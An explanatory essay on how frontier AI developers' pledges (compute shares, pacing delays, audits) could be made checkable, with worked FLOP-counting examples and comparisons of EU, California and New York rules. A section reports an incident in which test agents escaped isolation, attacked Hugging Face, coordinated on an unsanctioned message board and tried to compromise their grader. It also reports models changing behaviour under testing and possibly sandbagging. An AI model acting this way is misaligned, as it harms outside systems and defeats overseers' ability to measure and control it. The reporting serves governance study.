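# Checkable commitments by frontier AI developers before compute and capability measures are agreed

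## Why developers are asked for commitments that nobody can yet measure

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. During 2026 the heads of several of these companies, and more than a thousand employees across the industry, called for some way to slow the work down. Any such slowdown would depend on promises, such as using no more than a certain amount of computing power or reporting honestly what a new model can do. A promise is a checkable commitment if someone outside the company (a government, a rival, an auditor, a civic group) can use evidence that the company does not fully control to establish whether it kept the promise. As of early December 2026, developers and governments have not agreed on the units for most of these promises, and most of the relevant figures come from the developers themselves.

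### How a model is made, and what the chips are doing

Training a large language model begins with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous body of text and code through the model, which repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the view of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that modern AI draws mostly on pretraining, and that later techniques bring out what the model can do.

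Reinforcement learning is the main one of those later techniques. The model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover novel insights*, Pachocki explains that this works best where answers are clearly right or wrong. A variant that learns from human judgements can handle less clear-cut problems but is harder to scale up. He also questions whether pretraining and reinforcement learning are separate stages, since reinforcement learning builds on what the model learned in pretraining. His doubt matters for any limit on pretraining, because such a limit depends on being able to tell the two stages apart.

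The developer then uses the model in-house, sometimes long before customers see it and sometimes without ever selling it. According to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, AI systems already write software, analyse experiments and help to develop later models. A model at this stage may be more capable than anything on the market, and outsiders may not know that it exists. The last stage is release, when the developer runs the model to answer customers' requests. Engineers call this inference.

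Each of these stages uses chips. Pretraining uses a very large number of them for months on a single job. Reinforcement learning uses them to generate attempts at tasks and to adjust the model. In-house use requires chips for experiments and for the models that help with research, and a released model requires them for as long as customers use it.

The amount of calculation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take a standard laptop 30 million years.

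The usual unit for dividing chips among activities is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) in use for one hour. It works well because a company's scheduling software records which job used which chip and for how long. Leaked data examined by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, or 54 to 60 million GPU-hours. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told Transformer that Nvidia's later H100 is about three times as good, so the same run would take 18 to 20 million GPU-hours on the newer chip, although it would use the same number of FLOP.

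The researcher You also estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. Another estimate puts 44% of the company's compute (the processing work its chips do) at inference, which leaves a little over half for training and experiments together. These are outsiders' guesses about one company in one year, and the split may be quite different now. But they show why people who want to write limits are drawn to compute. Chips are scarce and can be counted, and a chip used for training can't serve customers at the same time.

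A model's capabilities are harder to measure than the resources used to build it. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

### From an escaped test to a call for pacing

In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models on cybersecurity tests in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. An unreleased research model, running with reduced safeguards, did most of this.

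METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated afterwards. It found that roughly 700 agents (models that act by themselves over many steps) attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym. The law firm Holland & Knight, in an analysis of the legal side of pacing, adds that the agents tried to compromise the system grading them.

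Late in the same month, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that later passed 1,200 signatures. Pacing here means deliberately delaying when developers reach a given level of capability. The signatories, including Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing down, but they did not ask for a pause. Their stated reason was that the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

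AI developers may need a government's help to slow their race because they face what the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties would both gain from restraint, but each does better by abandoning it whatever the other does. A developer that slows down alone loses its lead to the others. To escape the dilemma, each company must be able to see what the others are doing and respond, so a promise that rivals cannot check does almost nothing to change their behaviour. Much of the demand for measurement comes from this need to check, which would remain even if every developer were honest, because each would still have to know that the others were.

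On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons for it. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, the agents in the Hugging Face attack had shown a degree of misalignment (acting on aims their developers did not intend) that he thought could be catastrophic in a more capable swarm. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. Amodei had seen little point in the calls for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks by studying them. He argued that an extra year or two would now be well spent.

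His plan has three steps:

- Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access of the kind an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, reports incidents, and looks at the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares this to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
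- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the embedded evaluators. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same that day, and that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that by November evaluators had begun work with Anthropic and a White House accord had advocated similar steps across the industry. In it he also proposes legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

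Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment. That seems right, but even an evaluator with access to a developer's offices and systems needs something definite to verify. Holland & Knight list three things he suggested developers might limit. The amount of training compute has an obvious unit, but the nature and structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI do not.

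### What stands in the way

Almost everything an outsider would want to know is in the developer's own records, and the developer decides how much of them to share. This was true even of the July attack, about which OpenAI was unusually forthcoming. The company published a 37-page report and brought in two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, which produced a 91-page report of their own. Yet OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the key events fell in that week, so the choice may have been reasonable, but OpenAI made it, and the investigators' report cannot establish what happened outside those dates. Amodei conceded the same about Anthropic's long safety reports in his September essay, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted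 in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

Even with the records open, the parties would have to agree on what the terms mean. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. In November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss (a model's average error in predicting the next token). It published its own values, measured on its internal code. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that each laboratory uses different data, so a rival's values would not be comparable.

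In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argues that companies should start on voluntary standards in parallel with legislation because "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly". What is worth measuring can also change while laws are being drafted. Each early GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and in 2024 pretraining compute would have looked like a sensible thing to cap. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, took less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, as Transformer reported, because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. An agreement that tracked only pretraining compute would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

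### Wrong figures and incomparable figures

People who distrust developers' numbers tend to treat two complaints as one. The first is that a figure is unreliable, because it is wrong or because the developer has picked it from a larger set that supports a different conclusion. The second is that a figure is unstandardised, meaning that it is correct but based on a definition that others do not share.

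A developer can honestly report a test score that is itself unreliable. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic says that its models, in some scenarios, recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. The company considers it possible that a model could "sandbag", deliberately doing worse on an assessment of dangerous abilities. The score would then be too low, whereas a successful break-in to the grading system would make it too high.

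The other complaint is that a measurement depends on how it is made. The GPT-4 training run took at least 54 million GPU-hours if counted in A100 chips and 18 million if converted to H100s, and neither figure is wrong. Test scores have the same weakness. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises a post in which Anthropic warned that results can shift with whether the questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and even with the order of the answer options.

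Unreliable figures and unstandardised figures need different remedies. To check an unreliable figure, outsiders need access to the logs, to the model so that they can rerun the test, or to an independent record such as a power bill. To compare unstandardised figures, they need a shared definition, or at least a published method that lets others recompute the number their own way. Applying the wrong remedy wastes effort. An auditor can correctly certify that a developer used 20 million GPU-hours last quarter, but comparing that figure with a rival's is still worthless if only the rival counts rented chips. A common definition doesn't stop a company from leaving out a bad month.

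One developer can open its records to an assessor (an outside organisation with access to its systems) without asking anybody, but a shared definition requires several rivals to agree. Holland & Knight note that embedded evaluators require no coordination between competitors. The firm warns that a US court could treat an agreement to slow down as an illegal restriction of output. Agreeing on how to count is a milder step, but those talks would have to come first, and nobody has finished them.

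Until shared measures are agreed, a developer's own unit of measurement can still make some commitments checkable. If a developer promises to halve some activity by its own count, an auditor can check that promise, provided the developer counts the same way at the baseline (the earlier value used for comparison) and at the later date. That count can't be used to check a promise to go no faster than a competitor.

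## The parts of a checkable commitment, tried on real pledges

A developer that promises to halve some activity by its own count has chosen a unit. For outsiders to check the promise, the developer must also specify which sites the count covers, which months it compares, and who may read the logs. Four public statements made between 2023 and 2026 each left some of these details open, which limited what outsiders could find out.

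### What a promise has to settle

Here is an invented promise, in units that developers already use:

> From January 1 to March 31, 2027, we and our subsidiaries will spend no more than 20 million H100-hours on training models, across all the chips we own or rent. An auditor approved by the government will compare our scheduling logs with the data centres' power bills and publish the result by April 30. If we have exceeded the limit, we will start no new training run until July 31.

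An H100-hour is one Nvidia H100 GPU running for one hour, and the auditor counts other chips as the number of H100s that would do the same work. The promise has eight parts, and each guards against a different failure.

| Part | In the invented promise | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Processing time spent on training | "We will slow down" could refer to chips, staff or product launches, and the developer can point to whichever fell. |
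| Unit | H100-hours | The developer switches to chips that are three times as fast and does three times the work in the same number of chip-hours. |
| Boundary | The company and its subsidiaries, and all chips they own or rent | A training run on rented chips drops out of the count. |
| Period | January 1 to March 31, 2027 | The developer can always answer that it will comply later. |
| Limit or baseline | 20 million | If the promise is only to use "less than before", the developer can choose an unusually busy month for the comparison. |
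| Source of evidence | Scheduling logs and power bills | Outsiders have only the developer's word. |
| Who may inspect | An approved auditor, who publishes the result | The logs exist, but nobody outside the company reads them. |
| What follows a breach | No new training run until July 31 | Breaking the promise costs the developer nothing except bad publicity. |

If the quantity, unit, boundary, period or limit is missing, two honest people can read the same logs and disagree about whether the developer kept its word. The evidence and the right to inspect it are there in case the developer is mistaken or dishonest. Checking doesn't strictly require a consequence, since an outsider can establish a breach even if nothing happens to the developer as a result. But a rival deciding whether to hold back its own training will want to know what would happen to the developer after a breach.

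US law already sets a similar test for some agreements with private companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national security risks and can impose conditions on them. A former CFIUS negotiator explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the law requires these agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The eight parts don't cover effectiveness. If the developer in the example had never planned to use more than 10 million H100-hours, its promise would achieve nothing, even if an auditor could check it perfectly.

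### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promises the effort 20% of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" at the top, and "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" further down. The four years might be the period within which OpenAI would use a fixed amount of compute, or the period for which it would set aside a fifth of its chips. The South China Morning Post reported the pledge without the words "to date", which could lead a reader to expect a share that grew as OpenAI bought more chips.

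Less than eleven months later, Kahn reported in Fortune that the company had not kept the promise (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its compute budget never came close to 20% and that executives repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One of them said the team never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

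These readings differ greatly. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured enough chips for 100 million GPU-hours a year (an illustrative figure, not an estimate).

| Reading | First year | Fourth year | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 million GPU-hours | 20 million | 80 million |
| 5% every year | 5 million | 5 million | 20 million |
| 1% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1 million | 17 million | 20 million |

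In the first year, the researchers would get twenty times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. The totals also depend on whether "secured" covers only the chips that OpenAI was already using or also those it had ordered for later delivery.

No outsider could have shown a breach in May 2024 from the wording alone. If most of the compute was to come in the fourth year, OpenAI had until July 2027 to deliver it. Kahn's sources also described one team's budget. OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, so compute that another team spent on the problem might have counted.

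I don't think this rescues the pledge.

 

The sources agreed about how little the team received, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The company had also disbanded the team by the time the report came out, which makes a large allocation in the fourth year hard to believe. Kahn's report is good evidence that OpenAI abandoned the pledge as most readers would have understood it. But his sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and a commitment should not rely on people taking that risk.

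OpenAI already had most of what an auditor would have needed, because it kept an internal compute budget and reassessed it every quarter. It could have published how much compute it had secured by July 2023, set a minimum for each year, and let an auditor read the budget. The remaining dispute would have been over which jobs counted as alignment research.

### A share that had already moved

In 2026 Mark Chen, a research executive at OpenAI, reportedly told MIT Technology Review that 5 to 10% of the company's compute had moved to safety. Chen was describing something OpenAI had already done, not making a promise, but an outsider would still need most of the eight parts to check whether his statement is true.

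The choice of which compute to count could alone account for the whole range. An outside estimate mentioned earlier put inference at 44% of OpenAI's compute. If that still held, 10% of the compute left for training and experiments would be less than 6% of the total. "Moved" is also unclear. It could mean that safety's share rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, or that it rose to 5 to 10%. The figure also doesn't commit OpenAI to keeping that compute on safety.

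OpenAI gave a different number in August 2026, saying that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for other work, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. For every 100 GPU-hours of ordinary work, monitoring would use another 20, or about 17% of the combined 120. If OpenAI monitored everything it ran and counted the monitoring as safety, its safety share would be well above Chen's range. The two figures are compatible if the monitoring covers only some of OpenAI's work, or if Chen's range excludes it.

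### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits" at length:

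- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

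An outsider could fairly easily check part of this, namely whether a company has an external auditor and a board committee. But the signatories set no deadline, so a company with no auditor in 2027 can say it is still looking for one.

The quality of the controls is much harder to check. The accord has no test for whether controls are "robust". An auditor who asks whether they operate "as intended" is measuring them against the company's own intentions, so a company can pass with weak controls if they work as it planned. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, so each of the six companies could pass a different audit. The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the results.

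The former CFIUS negotiator objects in Homeland Security Newswire to the pledge's verbs. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers, and a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove such a statement false. They used "will" only when promising to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Even that promise is weak, since it sets no date for the first meeting or the first standard.

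The complaint goes a little too far, because the accord closes with a declaration that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also described it as a commitment, writing in a post that the leaders of every major American lab "have committed to implementing" the controls and audits (reproduced in the Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). He told reporters that the accord was a start (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Londono likewise considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, with questions left open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). Much depends on the meetings, which at least give six companies a reason to discuss a shared way of counting.

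### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's pledges of November 30, 2026, look more precise because they contain numbers. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable.

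The six weeks run from Anthropic's original planned start date. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the start moved from November to January, with a further extension if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. A move from November to January could be anywhere from 32 days (November 30 to January 1) to 91 days (November 1 to January 31). A start on January 2 would honour the pledge only if Anthropic had originally planned to start by November 21. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects, nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day pretraining begins.

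The only evidence for the delay comes from Anthropic, but one of its documents is stronger evidence than an essay. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on October 26 in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Tech Trenches treats this as a sign that Anthropic was presenting old news as leadership, but also concludes that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in an S-1 carries legal risk. The filing therefore supports the existence of a delay, although it can't confirm the length.

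Starting later also may not delay the finish. If Anthropic has more chips available in January than it had in November, it can train the same model faster and recover some of the time. Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But a rival cares about when the finished model is ready to use, and Anthropic made no promise about that date. How the company uses the time is easier to observe from inside. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is moving technical staff to safety and security projects and setting up new computing systems to protect model weights (the internal numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. An evaluator with access could see whether those systems exist.

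The 14-day wait has a different problem with its start date, because "after training" could mean several dates. Pretraining ends first, reinforcement learning may continue for weeks, and the developer can save usable copies of the model along the way. Researchers who use one of those copies before training ends get much of the benefit without touching the finished model. Anthropic would also have to decide which models trigger the wait. Tech Trenches reports that it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and outsiders have no measure for deciding whether such updates "advance the frontier".

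Alignment, security and safety research are exempt from the wait, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Tech Trenches adds that Amodei's essay does not commit anyone to checking the 14 days or to publishing a log of the jobs that used the new model. The criticism is fair, but these gaps are the easiest to close. Scheduling software can record which jobs used a model and when, and Anthropic already works with outside evaluators. If the company defined the end of training, listed the exempt projects in advance and let the evaluators read the log, the 14-day wait would be checkable without any agreement among rivals. Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time. He also wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait longer, for 60 to 90 days, and a law would need the same definitions.

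### Whether a broken promise counts as deception

None of the four statements specifies what happens if the company breaks its commitment. Duball reports that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism for the accord and that Trump called it "morally binding". Critics conclude that it is toothless. The former CFIUS negotiator argues that it does not change the companies' commercial incentives. Duball also quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who says that reducing the risks takes legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race.

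The contrary view is that a public promise already has legal force. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has used it against companies that broke privacy promises. In 2014 it charged Snapchat with deceiving users by promising that their messages would disappear, although recipients could easily save them. No law required messages to disappear, so the FTC based its charge on the company's own claim. Snapchat settled and accepted 20 years of monitoring by an independent privacy professional.

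Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, the agency asks whether a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If reasonable consumers could take a vague claim in several ways and one of them is false, the company is answerable for that one. The FTC can also demand internal records, which would supply the evidence that outsiders lack.

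Even so, the theory fits these pledges unevenly. For the 20% pledge, the FTC could obtain OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets, but it would have to show that reasonable people expected a particular amount by a particular date, and that this expectation mattered to customers. Probably few people chose a chatbot because of one research team's share of the chips. Changing course is not automatically deceptive either. OpenAI may have meant the pledge in July 2023 and dropped it later, whereas Snapchat kept making its claim while it was false.

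The accord is a better candidate in one respect, because its signatories could hardly argue that the audits were irrelevant to customers. According to the text in Republic World, they said the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. If a company told customers that it had an external auditor and had none, the FTC would have a straightforward case. If the auditor existed but the controls were weak, the agency would have to prove that the controls were not "robust", and the company could reply that it had only stated a belief about what companies should do.

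Anthropic's pledge to wait 14 days would give the FTC a more specific public statement to test. A log showing that researchers used a new model to improve its successor on the fifth day would contradict that statement, unless Anthropic could show that the work was exempt. The two sides would probably dispute whether the exemption applied, because Anthropic did not define it.

Legal force alone would not solve this problem. The blog thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that a determined company couldn't easily game. Deception law is also slow. A first violation usually leads to an order about future conduct, with fines only if the company breaks it. Such an order can define terms and appoint an outside monitor, as Snapchat's did, but the training run at issue would be long over by then.

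## Counting the compute used to train a model

A cap of 20 million H100-hours limits how long a developer can run its chips, whereas laws that single out the most advanced AI models count the arithmetic operations used to train each one. California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union has one at 10^25. Developers have to estimate this number, either from the model's design and the amount of training data or from the chips and the time they ran. The same model can be above a legal threshold by one method and below it by the other.

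### Estimating from the model

A language model contains billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a prediction costs roughly 2 FLOP per parameter. In training, the software then works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, which costs roughly 4 more. This gives the standard formula:

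> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how companies should apply the EU's AI Act. They include this formula and cite a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues for it. Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters (2 × 10^11) is pretrained on 50 trillion tokens (5 × 10^13). During reinforcement learning, it then generates 120 trillion tokens (1.2 × 10^14) while attempting tasks. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, instead of the 6 used in pretraining, because it needs only the prediction step.

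| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Generating attempts | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^14) | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Total | | 1.08 × 10^26 |

The model passes 10^26 FLOP only if the compute used to generate tokens counts. The table leaves out the adjustments the software makes after scoring the attempts, which take 6 FLOP per parameter for every token the model learns from. If the developer discards most attempts and trains on a tenth of the generated tokens, these adjustments add 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, bringing the total without generation to 7.4 × 10^25. If the model learned from more than about 28% of the tokens, the total would pass 10^26 even without generation.

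Outsiders can easily misapply the formula. Many large models are sparse, so each token passes through only some of their parameters. Suppose the invented model has 1.6 trillion parameters in total and uses 200 billion for any one token. An outsider who knows only the total would put pretraining at 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, eight times the correct figure. Developers also often train on the same text repeatedly, so counting each token in the dataset only once can make the estimate too low. One model in the Commission's guidelines made 164 passes through 61 billion tokens of data, so the formula should use about 10 trillion tokens.

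The formula also leaves out the compute used to compare each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the passage. The 2020 paper treats this compute as small if the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent a token) is well above one-twelfth of the passage length. The Commission's guidelines appear to misstate this condition, because they compare one-twelfth of the passage length with the number of parameters, which is far larger in any large model. With ordinary methods, training a model 16,000 numbers wide on passages of 200,000 tokens takes about twice the compute that the formula predicts. Most pretraining uses shorter passages, but reinforcement learning on long tasks may not.

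An auditor inside the company could avoid most of these mistakes by reading the model's configuration and the training logs. Developers treat both as trade secrets, so outsiders usually have to base their estimates on the chips.

### Estimating from the chips

The other formula needs no knowledge of the model:

> training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that the chip could do with no delays. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chip achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips.

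Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds). The run comes to 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, but only 7.8 × 10^25 at 30%. Both cases use 72 million GPU-hours, so an auditor could not tell from the GPU-hours alone whether the run passed 10^26 FLOP.

Utilisation is difficult to establish independently. Developers commonly calculate it by estimating the number of operations from the model's design and dividing by the number the chips could have done at peak. The result can't be used to check the design-based estimate, because it is calculated from that estimate. Nvidia's standard monitoring software also reports a figure called GPU utilisation, but this is the share of time the chip is doing any work, and it can be close to 100% while the chip achieves 40% of its peak. The Commission asks for "the average percentage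 of GPU utilisation" without excluding Nvidia's measure, which is the wrong one for calculating training compute.

The peak speed depends on numerical precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If an auditor measured utilisation against the 8-bit peak but multiplied it by the 16-bit speed, they would report about half the true figure for an 8-bit run. The formula based on parameters and tokens doesn't have this problem.

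The two methods also treat wasted and repeated work differently. When a run crashes, the developer restarts it from a saved copy and repeats some of the training. The chip logs include the repeated hours, but a count based on the finished model's training tokens does not. Training software may also discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. If it recalculates all of them, training takes 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, and the invented model's pretraining compute rises from 6 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission excludes this recalculation, so anyone counting the operations the chips performed would have to subtract it.

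One of the Commission's own examples suggests how far the two estimates can differ. For a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 H100 chip-hours to train, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula based on parameters and tokens would give the same answer only if the model had been trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model on the Commission's list. More likely, the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or some of the hours went to other work. The Commission applies only one method to each of the eight examples in its guidelines, so the discrepancy doesn't show. Such errors would be much easier to spot if developers reported both estimates.

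Even so, rough figures can settle some questions. The leaked chip count and training time for GPT-4, combined with the Commission's rounded peak speed for the A100 and a utilisation of 30 to 40%, give an estimate of between 1.7 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the training run. The range is wide, but all of it is above the EU's threshold.

### What the laws count

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

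New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and now closely follows California's law. The original text required a compute cost of more than $100 million as well as 10^26 operations. It also covered models made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, the training of a smaller model with the help of a larger one or its outputs. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the distillation rule applied if that step cost more than $5 million in compute. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law dropped both the cost test and the distillation rule.

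The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The AI Act's preamble says the total includes compute used for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, including generating synthetic data (training text written by a model). The Commission's guidelines say that, as a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

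| Does it count? | California and New York | EU, as the Commission reads the law |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, by name | Yes, though training a separate model to score the attempts does not |
| Synthetic data | The definition doesn't mention it | Yes if the data are private, including samples the developer throws away; no if they are public |
| Distillation | The definition doesn't mention it, and New York removed its rule | Training the larger model does not count, but running it to write private training data does |
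| Discarded runs | The definition has no rule for adding an abandoned run to the next model's total | Failed experiments do not count, but earlier training does if the new model reuses the parameters |

The invented model's status in California depends on whether the compute used to generate tokens counts. "Computing for reinforcement learning" most naturally includes generating the attempts, since the method can't work without them. But a developer could argue that only the adjustments train the model, and the definition is ambiguous on this point. The Commission is clearer about synthetic data. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. The same reasoning should apply to attempts in reinforcement learning.

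Distillation makes a larger difference. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a December 2024 article in Understanding AI, quotes SemiAnalysis as claiming that Anthropic finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it. The claim came from outside the company, but the method is plausible. Suppose a developer uses 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and 6 × 10^25 to train a small one. The large model has a trillion active parameters and generates 5 trillion tokens for the small one to learn from, which takes 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's rules, the small model's total is 7 × 10^25. If the large model's training counted too, the total would be 2.2 × 10^26. One reasonable argument for leaving it out is that a developer who used one large model to help train twenty small ones would otherwise count the same compute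 twenty times. But the small model may be nearly as capable as the large one, and New York's original rule was presumably meant to address that.

Developers don't have to add the compute from an abandoned training run to the next model's total, but the run can still bring a company under California's SB 53 before it has finished training any model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out that the law defines a frontier developer as one that has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model.

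The rules for modified models also differ. California adds the compute used for later modifications to the original total. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would instead have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning a model it already covered, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. In the EU, a developer's own later training counts toward the same model's total, but another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 2 × 10^25. If the modifying company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the 10^25 threshold. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the same model would therefore be responsible for the result only if the original developer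 had kept its figure secret and the company couldn't estimate it.

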